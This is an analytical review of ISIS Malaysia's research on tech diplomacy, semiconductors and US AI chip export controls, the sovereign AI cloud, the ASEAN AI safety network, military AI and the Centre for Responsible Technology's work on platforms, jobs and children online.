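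The pillars fit the second definition well enough, but under that definition tech diplomacy is mostly a better-coordinated version of the digital and cyber diplomacy Malaysia already conducts. That would be useful, though less new than Khoo suggests. To keep the first definition, Khoo would have to start from what Malaysia wants companies to do, such as remove fraudulent advertisements or test AI models in Malay, and assign each demand to an agency that can offer or withhold something in return.

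Khoo illustrates the framework with AI governance, proposing that officials first assess where the country stands, then invest in capacity, choose diplomatic initiatives and track the results. Khoo says Malaysia takes no part in the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, and has only a limited presence in AI discussions at UNESCO and the OECD. Malaysia could invest in a standards liaison office inside the National AI Office, then seek observer status on the ISO/IEC committee, coordinate ASEAN's contributions to the Global Partnership on AI, and join the dialogue and scientific panel on AI that the UN set up in 2025.

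Officials would run into several problems if they followed the mapping as it stands. Standards Malaysia is not among the lead bodies for AI, although Khoo elsewhere calls it the country's primary liaison to ISO and IEC. Khoo also lists Malaysia as a member of the OECD, which it has never joined. The Global Partnership on AI has been part of the OECD's work since 2024, so a Malaysian role there would depend on the members' consent. If Malaysia wanted OpenAI to check a new model for dangerous answers in Malay, it is unclear which of the three lead bodies would ask, or why OpenAI would agree.

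The foreign examples help only a little with that last problem. Khoo credits Denmark's ambassador with improving the platforms' compliance with Danish and EU rules, and Singapore's approach with achieving high compliance with its data protection law, but cites no evidence for either effect. Denmark can also rely on the EU's laws and market. Singapore has no tech ambassador, but it hosts the regional headquarters of several large firms and writes rules for data and trade into digital economy agreements with countries such as Chile and New Zealand. Malaysia can't copy Switzerland's combination of research in Zurich and international organisations in Geneva. India's model would be the easiest to adopt elsewhere. In 2020 its foreign ministry opened a division for emerging technologies, which coordinates the country's positions on AI, data and platforms and connects domestic ministries with embassies.

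Khoo's most concrete proposal is to post digital envoys to Geneva, San Francisco and ASEAN forums, backed by a training track in the diplomatic service. The envoy in San Francisco would meet the relevant companies, which three of the seven pillars don't require anyone to do. The executive summary also calls for an inter-ministerial task force, but the recommendations rely on two existing bodies, the National Cybersecurity Committee and the National Digital Economy and 4IR Council. The prime minister chairs the council, so it has the authority to settle disputes between ministries, but someone would still have to prepare a common position between its meetings.

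A national scorecard would track contacts with companies, progress on each pillar and influence on global norms, but Khoo suggests no indicators for it. Meetings would be easiest for officials to count, but a better measure would be how often a company changed a policy after Malaysia asked it to.

The largest omission is semiconductors. Khoo's case for Malaysian tech diplomacy begins with the country's place in the chip industry, but none of the seven pillars covers chips, and the trade ministry, which deals with them, doesn't lead any pillar.

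### The semiconductor work

The institute had studied the industry the year before. Malaysia does about 13% of the world's chip assembly, testing and packaging, the late stages that turn finished wafers into usable components. Said and Tan (2024) looked at how it could earn more by doing harder packaging work or by moving into the earlier stages of design and wafer fabrication. The earlier stages look more attractive because, by their figures, outsourced packaging and testing may capture only 6% of the supply chain's value, against 57% for the most lucrative type of company.

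They nevertheless recommend making advanced packaging the immediate priority and turning to chip design later. Advanced packaging combines several chips closely in one component, which AI processors increasingly need. Malaysia already has packaging factories and customers, and Said and Tan think India is at least a decade from matching high-end work. This order is sensible for a country short of designers, but the government has not followed it strictly. In March 2025 it agreed to pay the British firm Arm US$250 million over ten years for chip designs and technology, according to Yusof (2025), in *Farlina Said was quoted in Benar News*.

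Said and Tan are less convincing on the shortage of engineers. They propose publicity that would make electronics a source of national pride, as in China and Vietnam. But they cite a 2022 report in which 35% of the electrical engineers surveyed had started on less than RM2,000 a month. Publicity will not raise starting pay, so graduates who can earn more in Singapore will still have a reason to leave.

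The economics team took up the subject on 25 March 2025, at a workshop with King's College London on how geopolitical crises disrupt supply chains. The programme from ISIS Malaysia (2025) lists discussants from the Malaysia Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip design company Infinecs Systems and a local research group. In the resulting brief, *Supply chains and geopolitical crisis*, published in December, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2025) rate each type of crisis by likelihood and impact. They conclude that economic and technological competition is the most immediate danger to Malaysia, ahead of war or natural disaster.

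Tariffs had done limited damage by then, because the United States had exempted almost 81% of Malaysia's semiconductor exports to it from the 19% rate. Singh and colleagues worried more that Washington and Beijing would start restricting what third countries could do, forcing Malaysia to choose a side. They advise it to stay non-aligned, keep talking to American investors and find more partners. They also want more public money for the industry, and regular ministry workshops with the semiconductor association, one of whose directors had spoken at the workshop. They don't say what Malaysia should do if one power allows access to its chips only if Malaysia turns away customers from the other, as the United States roughly did within a year.

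### American export controls

Said had followed the controls since January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule that sorted countries into three tiers to limit AI chip exports. She told BenarNews that the restrictions were likely to slow the semiconductor sector, including activity linked to data centres, Yusof reported. The forecast was never tested, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

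The United States also wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, the trade minister said in March 2025 (Fortune, 2025). On 14 July the trade ministry began to require permits for exporting high-performance American AI chips, with at least 30 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). Baker McKenzie explain that the directive also covers chips in transit and uses a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act that concerns weapons of mass destruction. On 16 July, Said discussed robust enforcement and a smooth transition for industry in BFM 89.9's *AI Chip Trade* (2025).

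A permit system covers only chips that leave Malaysia, so enforcing it could not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power from a Malaysian data centre, which is the main gap.

The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses both routes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the two main changes. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or user is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. A separate licence requirement applies to chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

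Malaysia chose to cooperate with the US rules on AI chips. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government also asked Washington for clarification, looked into alleged re-exports and planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Six days later, Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that officials were preparing an advisory for operators after the United States targeted entities in Malaysia. It also mentions a New York Times report that the firm Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate.

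A great deal of investment depends on how strictly Washington applies the rule. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion in data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that projects counting on Chinese demand for AI are now at risk. A country would want a tech diplomacy strategy for this kind of dispute, which involves American officials, American chip makers and Chinese customers, but no one would be in charge of handling it under CDAF-D+.

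### The sovereign AI cloud

Export controls are also central to Khoo's case for a state-run cloud. In October 2025 the prime minister set aside RM2 billion (about US$490 million, according to 9DASHLINE's *Malaysia's gamble*) for a "sovereign AI cloud". The cloud would let Malaysian bodies train, store and run AI models on government-controlled computers inside the country. ISIS Malaysia (2025) published Khoo's note on the plan, *Owning the future*, on 27 October.

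Khoo treats sovereignty as keeping a choice of suppliers and some control over what happens to data and services, rather than as self-sufficiency. Malaysia relies on American cloud providers, which answer to the American government, and Khoo points to reports that US technology firms reconsidered serving the International Criminal Court after Washington threatened sanctions. Khoo also argues that countries without their own computing capacity may lose access to advanced chips as export controls tighten.

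The first argument is good because a foreign company can't switch off a ministry's service on instructions from abroad if the government runs its own machines. Government ownership also solves part of the problem Said left open in 2022, that a server in Malaysia could still fall under American law because of who owned it.

The second argument counts against the plan, because a sovereign cloud needs the same imported chips. Existing machines would keep running during a dispute, but the government could not expand or replace them without a supplier. The November 2026 rule has made this worse. A qualifying American cloud company can now bring advanced chips into Malaysia without a licence, subject to reporting, while a facility owned by the Malaysian government would need one. For now, it is easier to get computing power from foreign providers, although the project is meant to reduce reliance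 on them.

Khoo acknowledges that Malaysian data centres depend on foreign engineering and imported hardware, and proposes procurement rules that favour local assembly, research and staff. The rules could create skilled jobs in servers, racks and cooling, but they would not produce a Malaysian substitute for Nvidia's processors. They would also probably raise the price of a project whose budget is small, at less than 2% of the data centre and cloud investment Malaysia drew in nine months of 2026. The note doesn't estimate how many chips the money would buy or what the cloud would cost to run.

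The note doesn't discuss Chinese chips, the obvious alternative. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a sovereign AI system that used Huawei's chips. Loo's *Unpacking Sovereign AI* describes the debate those chips set off about whether sovereign AI was viable at all. Buying from Huawei would replace some dependence on American suppliers with dependence on a Chinese one, and could displease the United States. In July 2026 NACSA and MCMC signed a memorandum on sovereign AI and quantum computing with IBM, an American supplier (IBM, 2026).

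The note should cover MCMC's role in the project in more detail. The regulator is to develop the cloud, according to Newswav's *RM2b Sovereign AI Cloud to drive Malaysia’s digital Independence and economic growth*. It also licenses the commercial providers that may compete with that cloud for public customers.

Khoo's example of home-grown AI is ILMU, a language model from YTL AI Labs and Universiti Malaya that handles Malay and local dialects. It is a reasonable candidate for such a cloud because foreign developers have less incentive to serve those languages well. But Khoo offers no test results and concedes that ILMU's developers have not fully described its training data, so the claim that it reflects national values is hard to check.

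### The ASEAN AI safety network

Khoo had considered Malaysia's ability to lead abroad before either October note. In January 2025 Malaysia offered to lead an ASEAN network on AI safety, and in a February commentary Khoo argued that pooling effort made more sense than setting up ten separate institutes. Many ASEAN members lack the laboratories and specialists to audit an AI company's systems or find bias in them. Through a network, members could share tools and staff, and common standards would keep the better-equipped members from getting too far ahead.

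In the commentary, Khoo proposes three phases. The first is to agree on definitions, guidelines and risk assessment, the second is to run training and pilot projects, and the third is to set up a permanent network that includes companies and civil society. Khoo's precedent for the network is ASEAN's human rights commission, which is discouraging because governments appoint its members, it decides by consensus and it has no power to investigate abuses. A safety network set up the same way could publish guidance but could not make a company or a government hand over a system for testing.

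Khoo also warned that the new National AI Office had to get its domestic frameworks in order before it could lead credibly. ASEAN's leaders moved faster than Khoo advised. They adopted a declaration establishing the network in October 2025, after a feasibility study by the fourth industrial revolution centre at MyDIGITAL, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025). The network was not yet operating. It is meant to support ASEAN's digital officials with research and training, and Malaysia plans to host a permanent secretariat.

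Thirteen months later, Malaysia's safety institute was still in development, so the prospective host had no established testing body to lend the network staff or methods. Khoo's doubt was justified, but the declaration is still a diplomatic result for Malaysia's year as chair, and Malaysia might have lost the chance to get one if it had waited until it was ready domestically.

### Cyber exercises and military AI

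The programme's events in 2025 were closer to Said's original field. On 10 and 11 June, she and Farah Nabilah ran a workshop in Siem Reap, Cambodia, on ASEAN's cyber security cooperation since 2017 and on new threats. On 22 and 23 September, ahead of a workshop on AI and cross-border security, she facilitated a tabletop exercise in which members of Malaysia's security sector talked through a cyber crisis. ISIS Malaysia lists the topics of these meetings but no findings. Such exercises are most useful when they reveal problems, such as two agencies each expecting the other to call the telephone company. There are good reasons to keep such results private, but outsiders therefore can't judge what the exercise achieved.

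At the half-day colloquium on military AI on 25 April, one speaker, Manoj Hajrani, described gaps in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. According to ISIS Malaysia, Hajrani warned that Southeast Asia would remain a consumer of military AI unless its countries took a common position. A common position might win the region better rules, but its countries would still need money, engineers and chips to produce military AI.

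Said commented in The Star's *‘Malaysia moving at own pace’* (summer 2025) that the armed forces would have to train and keep specialists, and that joint operations raise questions of sovereignty when allies' algorithms have to work together.

Khoo developed the subject a year later in Stratsea's *Security by Algorithm?* (2026). Khoo mainly argues that Malaysia will probably first use AI to combine data from many sensors and agencies, rank threats and decide which warnings reach a commander, rather than in autonomous weapons. Khoo calls these uses "decision architecture". At sea, for instance, the navy, the police and the maritime enforcement agency have overlapping duties. If software ranks the vessels that all three are watching, its ranking may replace the discussion in which they would have compared their views.

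Errors in such a system are easy to miss. If it learns from past patrols that a certain type of fishing boat is harmless, it will rank those boats low, no one will inspect them, and the absence of incidents will seem to confirm the ranking. Khoo warns that distortions of this kind can build up without proper testing and oversight, but doesn't propose a test. One simple safeguard would be for officers to regularly inspect a random sample of the vessels the software ranked low.

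The essay does not identify any AI system that the Malaysian armed forces use, or any case in which one has failed, so it is mostly a forecast. Its account of the institutions is more concrete. The defence ministry set up a cyber and electromagnetic division in 2020, but the division's mandate is still unsettled. The armed forces compete with private employers for a small pool of specialists, depend on civilian agencies for data and expertise, and have turned to Turkish defence firms for technology. Khoo adds that the sovereign AI cloud, which the government presents mainly as an economic project, could also affect how the forces combine their data and whom they depend on for technology.

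Khoo describes defence AI governance as less developed than civilian rules. The AI Governance Bill is unlikely to change that, since the government's consultation proposed exempting national defence and security. Any duty to test these systems would have to come from the defence ministry, which would also be their main user.

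## The Centre for Responsible Technology and the work on online platforms

Before turning to tech diplomacy, Samantha Khoo wrote about social media as a research intern with Harris Zainul, then the institute's deputy director of research. In July 2024 the government announced that large social media and messaging services would need a licence under the law that MCMC enforces. In *Bumpy road to good intentions?*, Zainul and Khoo (2024) supported the idea, provided there were safeguards against abuse and against curtailing free speech. They argued that harsher punishments and awareness campaigns against online scams did not address the platforms where scammers find their victims, and that a licence could make platforms more accountable.

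In August, the Asia Internet Coalition, an industry group that includes Google, Meta and X, asked the prime minister to pause the plan because the rules were unclear, according to the South China Morning Post's *Google, Meta, X urge Malaysia’s Anwar to pause ‘unworkable’ social media licensing plan*. In its open letter, the coalition also said that nobody could expect a platform to register under such conditions. Wong (2024) reported in *No platform expected to apply for Malaysia’s social media licence without clarity* that the coalition later removed that line and its members' logos.

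Zainul and Khoo answered the letter in the *New Straits Times* with *Social media platforms cannot hide behind "narrative of neutrality"* (2024). They made four objections to leaving the platforms to regulate themselves:

- Platforms are not neutral, because their algorithms choose what people see in order to keep them using the service.
- Scams, child sexual abuse material and hate speech continue to spread despite the platforms' own rules.
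- Nobody outside the companies knows how many moderators work on Malaysia, or how well they know its languages.
- Transparency reports contain only what the companies choose to include.

The coalition had praised cooperation with the Communications and Multimedia Content Forum, which oversees industry self-regulation in Malaysia. But Zainul and Khoo pointed out that none of the platforms the coalition represented had subscribed to the forum's Content Code, which is their best evidence.

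In their reply, they did not deal with the complaint that the rules were unclear. The failure of self-regulation also does not show that a licence from MCMC would work better. Six weeks earlier they had asked for safeguards, but in the reply they only encouraged readers to be sceptical of government overreach. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression organisation, warned with Malaysia's Centre for Independent Journalism (CIJ) and others that licensing was a misguided attempt to increase control over online speech. These groups had reason to worry, since MCMC has ordered internet providers to block the websites of several media outlets seen as critical of the government. The platforms may well moderate badly and MCMC may well misuse licensing, but the reply deals only with the first problem.

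### The ASEAN guidelines

Malaysia took the subject to ASEAN in 2025. The deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, described plans for regional guidelines on safe and responsible social media use and a report on each member's regulations, according to The Star's *Malaysia leads Asean social media safety guidelines development* (2025). The two workshops that Harris, Khoo and their colleagues ran that May were part of this work. At the first, on 6 May, participants commented on draft recommendations grouped under regulation, education, collaboration and sustainability. The second, on 22 May, was used to check the findings and whether the draft was feasible in every member state, ISIS Malaysia reported.

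Officials expected to finish the guidelines within three months, according to Bernama's *ASEAN Member States Commit to a Safe, Inclusive Digital Environment* (2025). They evidently took longer. Bernama's *Cambodia Supports Malaysia’s ASEAN-Level Social Media Safety Guidelines* (2026) reported that Cambodia's information ministry was still praising Malaysia's leadership in "drafting" them in June 2026. There is no sign that ASEAN has adopted them since. The region's information ministers next meet in Cambodia in 2027, according to VietnamPlus' *ASEAN ministers approve Kuala Lumpur declaration on safe social media use*.

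ASEAN's leaders did adopt a separate text at their October 2025 summit, the *Kuala Lumpur Declaration on Safe and Responsible Use of Social Media Platforms*. Its title is almost the same as that of the guidelines, but it is a political commitment, whereas the guidelines are supposed to provide practical advice. The declaration was probably easier to agree on, because members with very different ideas of harmful speech can all sign a commitment to safety.

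### How the centre works

The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, launched the Centre for Responsible Technology (CERT) on 15 January 2026. The centre says it resulted from a collaboration between ISIS Malaysia and MCMC and was "set up as an autonomous research centre". The launch panel included the heads of the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation and the National AI Office and executives from Microsoft and Vantage Data Centers (Centre for Responsible Technology, 2026), but no speaker from civil society.

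Malaysia had temporarily restricted Grok, the chatbot on X, over harmful images. Fahmi said at the event that the restriction would stay until the company could show that users could no longer make such images. He also said that enforcement under the Online Safety Act had removed about 27,000 pieces of harmful content in the first two weeks of the year, about 76% of it scams and illegal gambling, according to Free Malaysia Today's *New research body launched to boost tech governance*.

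The Centre for Responsible Technology (CERT) has four research areas, according to its *About us* page. "Society" covers work, communities and civic life, and "sustainability" covers the environmental impacts of data centres and how technology can reduce such impacts. "Safety" covers disinformation, scams and biased algorithms, and "security" covers the rivalry over chips, supply chains and software standards.

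CERT's remit is wider than that of the Cyber and Technology Policy programme, which mostly studies how states should secure and govern technology. The two overlap on security. Farlina Said, who heads the programme, is also on CERT's founding team. CERT also publishes work by researchers from the institute's economics and social policy programmes, so in practice it is more a way for several teams to publish on technology together than a separate team.

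The Vibes' *Govt maintains temporary ban on AI function in X app* (2026) reported the minister as saying that CERT's results would go to the cabinet "to form the basis of national technology policies". He did not explain the procedure. A research centre can't put a paper before the cabinet itself, so a minister has to sponsor it, and the obvious sponsor is the communications minister, who also oversees MCMC. Cabinet papers are secret in Malaysia, so outsiders can't easily find out which studies have reached the cabinet or what ministers thought of them.

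The centre's opening essay, *The imperative for responsible technology*, came out six days before the launch. In it, Abdullah (2026), the institute's chairman, argues that technological outcomes "are not predetermined" and that a society can decide whether, where and how to adopt a technology. He wants policymakers to distinguish AI systems by what they do. A model that helps a doctor find anomalies in a scan, for instance, carries different risks from one that sets insurance premiums by itself. He also worries that people who let generative AI do their thinking will get worse at thinking, and compares this with social media, whose harms became clear only after it was widely adopted.

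The distinction by use is sound, but the larger claim is harder to apply in a country that "takes" rather than "makes" technology, in the words of CERT's launch programme. Malaysia can restrict Grok or refuse a data centre, but it has little influence over what the next model can do.

### Which jobs AI affects

CERT's most substantial research so far is on work, and builds on a study that predates the centre. In July 2025 Cheng, Chong and colleagues (2025) published an index of how exposed Malaysian jobs are to generative AI, a joint project of the institute and the World Bank. They scored more than 20,000 tasks in the national classification of occupations by how far AI could do them, and combined the scores for each occupation. They then matched the occupations to the Labour Force Survey to see who holds which jobs.

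They estimated that 4.2 million workers, or 28% of the labour force, are highly exposed, and that another 2.5 million have medium-high exposure. Together these groups make up about 45% of workers, and today's AI could do at least 40% of their tasks. Exposure is higher among women, younger workers and people with degrees. Malay Mail overstated this by reporting that women and workers aged 25 to 34 were "more likely to be replaced". The World Bank used the study again in May 2026 and said that exposure does not automatically lead to job losses and that much depends on how firms adopt AI and how quickly workers retrain, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI impact on jobs in M'sia depends on adoption, reskilling* (2026).

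Such an index can overlook how much time workers spend on each task. Of the 12 tasks listed for receptionists, 11 involve keeping records or giving information, and AI can readily do them. The twelfth is welcoming visitors, which may take up half of a receptionist's day at a busy clinic. The index also describes the AI of early 2025, and newer models can do more, so the share of exposed workers is probably higher by now.

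In June 2026 CERT followed this up with *Labour market anxieties*, which examines actual job losses. It uses claims made between 2020 and 2025 to the Social Security Organisation (PERKESO), which runs Malaysia's employment insurance. Claims reached about 8,000 a month by December 2025, three times the level of 2022, and most of the increase came from employers cutting staff. The analysis compares occupations within the same broad group in the same month. The most exposed jobs had about 69% more losses than the average.

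The paper then distinguishes two ways of using AI, based on data from the AI company Anthropic about what people do with its Claude models. Jobs in which AI mostly does the task by itself had about 1.5 times the average rate of job loss, while jobs in which it mostly assists a person had lower rates. This fits the theory that automation leads to dismissals, but the usage data come from Claude's users and a list of American occupations, so they provide little direct evidence of how Malaysian employers use AI.

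The paper acknowledges that it can't show that AI caused the losses. PERKESO recorded detailed occupations only from 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so there is no way to check whether the same jobs were already doing badly. Many of these jobs are in technology and professional services, where firms had other reasons to cut staff after the pandemic.

The paper also suggests that its estimates are a lower bound, because the data exclude falls in hiring and probably miss many young and well-paid workers. But if a slump in the technology industry, rather than AI, explains part of the pattern, the estimates could just as well be too high.

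Chong turned the index into a tool for people who need another job. *Connecting skills to jobs* introduces an online map of 456 occupations that shows workers which job moves are feasible and which skills they lack. A move counts as feasible if the two jobs share at least one skill and the new one has lower AI exposure and a higher median wage.

Requiring only one shared skill is a low threshold for a match, although it helps that the tool ranks closer matches first. Its wage figures date from 2021, and it leaves out every job that pays the same or less, even though a dismissed worker may have to take one. The map does not yet show vacancies or link to courses, and Chong proposes connecting the tool to the government's job portal and training catalogue.

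### Children, loneliness and the June conference

CERT held its first Responsible Technology Conference on 15 June 2026, on childhood in the digital age. The keynote speaker was Hasnah Mohammed Hashim, a former Chief Judge of Malaya who chairs the Online Safety Committee. The Centre for Responsible Technology's *Responsible Technology Conference* (2026) programme had four sessions:

| Session | Main question | Speakers |
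|---|---|---|
| Safer online spaces | Has the Online Safety Act made children safer, and how does a minimum age of 16 fit in? | An official who helped draft the Act, MCMC's deputy managing director, UNICEF |
| AI companions | What do chatbot friendships do to children's ability to form real ones? | Alibaba Research Institute, the Content Forum, UNICEF, a clinical psychologist |
| Classroom technology | Has spending on it improved learning? | Education ministry, Google for Education, Teach For Malaysia |
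| Technology for the public good | Which regulations have reduced harm? | Ravi Iyer, a former Meta researcher |

These are good questions, but the choice of speakers made some of them hard to answer. The first session was about whether the Online Safety Act was working, and two of its three speakers had helped to write the Act or worked for the regulator that enforces it. In the third, one of the three speakers assessing classroom technology worked for a company that sells it. No free-expression group was on any panel. Two months earlier, in CIJ Malaysia's *Joint Letter to the Prime Minister of Malaysia* (2026), civil society organisations had urged the government to withdraw the age limit, and a signatory could have put the opposing case. CERT's conference page gives the questions and speakers but no conclusions.

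Tan and Nabilah address the first two subjects more fully in *Lonely by design*. They report that one in six Malaysian secondary school students felt persistently lonely in 2022, double the share a decade earlier. Five Malaysian studies found a link between social media and loneliness and four did not, but most of these studies were small. A newer study of more than 7,000 university students, by health ministry researchers, found a moderate association between loneliness and internet addiction.

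Tan and Nabilah tentatively conclude that social media contributes to loneliness, especially when people scroll passively or compulsively. The Malaysian evidence can't establish this, because lonely students may spend more time online. An American experiment offers better support. Undergraduates who limited their use to 30 minutes a day felt less lonely after two weeks, though there were only 230 participants, all older than the children the age limit concerns. Tan and Nabilah also find that the harms of AI companions are concentrated among heavy users and people with little social support.

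They recommend enforcing the rules on manipulative design, encouraging free play in schools and providing green spaces. These measures would still help a 16-year-old, who would see the same endless feed as before under an age limit. Farah Nabilah writes about younger children in *AI-fication of early childhood*.

### What the regulator's support means

MCMC provided what CERT calls "foundational support", but CERT does not say how much or for how long. According to Bernama, the minister said MCMC would provide "support and coordination", which suggests a continuing role. MCMC also licenses the platforms that CERT studies and enforces the Online Safety Act, so it has a stake in what the research finds.

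The risk is that CERT will go easy on MCMC, the regulator that supports it, rather than on technology companies. A regulator benefits from evidence that platforms do harm, because such evidence justifies more powers and a bigger budget, but much less from evidence that it removes lawful posts or uses its powers badly. Harris, a co-founder of CERT, had defended the case for licensing more than a year before the launch, so MCMC's support did not create that view. But without interfering with any paper, a regulator can choose to support researchers who already agree with it.

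In June 2026 ARTICLE 19 (2026) repeated its concern about MCMC's "excessive enforcement powers" and objected that a new Cybercrime Bill would extend them. Earlier that year, it and two Malaysian groups had responded to MCMC's draft codes on risk and child protection, in *Online Safety Act’s subsidiary instruments must uphold human rights*. No published criticism of CERT's ties to MCMC has surfaced, but the centre is less than a year old and few people outside government and the institute have written about it.

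There is a reasonable case for the arrangement. CERT has been promised a route to the cabinet, and research has little effect if nobody in government reads it. Public money could also be steadier than project-by-project funding. The usual alternative is money from the technology industry, which has its own interests. Huawei and Microsoft both supported earlier events at the institute. Good relations with the state can also give researchers access to data, as they did with the PERKESO records.

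The published disclaimers are less helpful. The one under Abdullah's essay says that his views are not necessarily those of CERT, ISIS Malaysia or MCMC. This protects the regulator from blame for the essay, but it doesn't tell readers whether MCMC chooses topics or sees drafts.

The Centre for Responsible Technology (CERT) has already criticised the government. Its *AI and climate considerations* (2026), which draws on 15 interviews in four countries, concludes that the data centre boom undermines Malaysia's climate goals. It says the government can't enforce its moratorium on non-AI data centres because neither officials nor operators know what the machines are being used for. It also warns that Malaysia may end up subsidising foreign companies' computing.

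The paper makes a strong case on electricity. By December 2024, 38 projects had signed supply agreements for up to 5.9 gigawatts, and the grid will probably depend on fossil fuels for more than 75% of its power until at least 2033. The paper cites a projection that data centres will use just over 5 gigawatts in 2035, which is less than the maximum already contracted. Either many of the projects will never run at full capacity or the projection is too low, and the paper doesn't say which.

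This is real criticism, but mostly of investment, energy and water policy, which other agencies handle. CERT has also published on subjects closer to MCMC's work. *Signals of harm* (2026) proposes indicators for monitoring violent extremism online and warns in its foreword that intervening too early can undermine rights. In *Justice beyond virality*, Venkiteswaran examines how platforms' design and incentives affect people's chances of redress. Neither is a study of how MCMC uses its powers.

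The 27,000 removals the minister announced at CERT's launch would be a good place to start. If 76% were scams and gambling, roughly 6,500 were something else. CERT could ask MCMC for a random sample of those, have outside lawyers check how many were lawful, and publish the result whatever it is.
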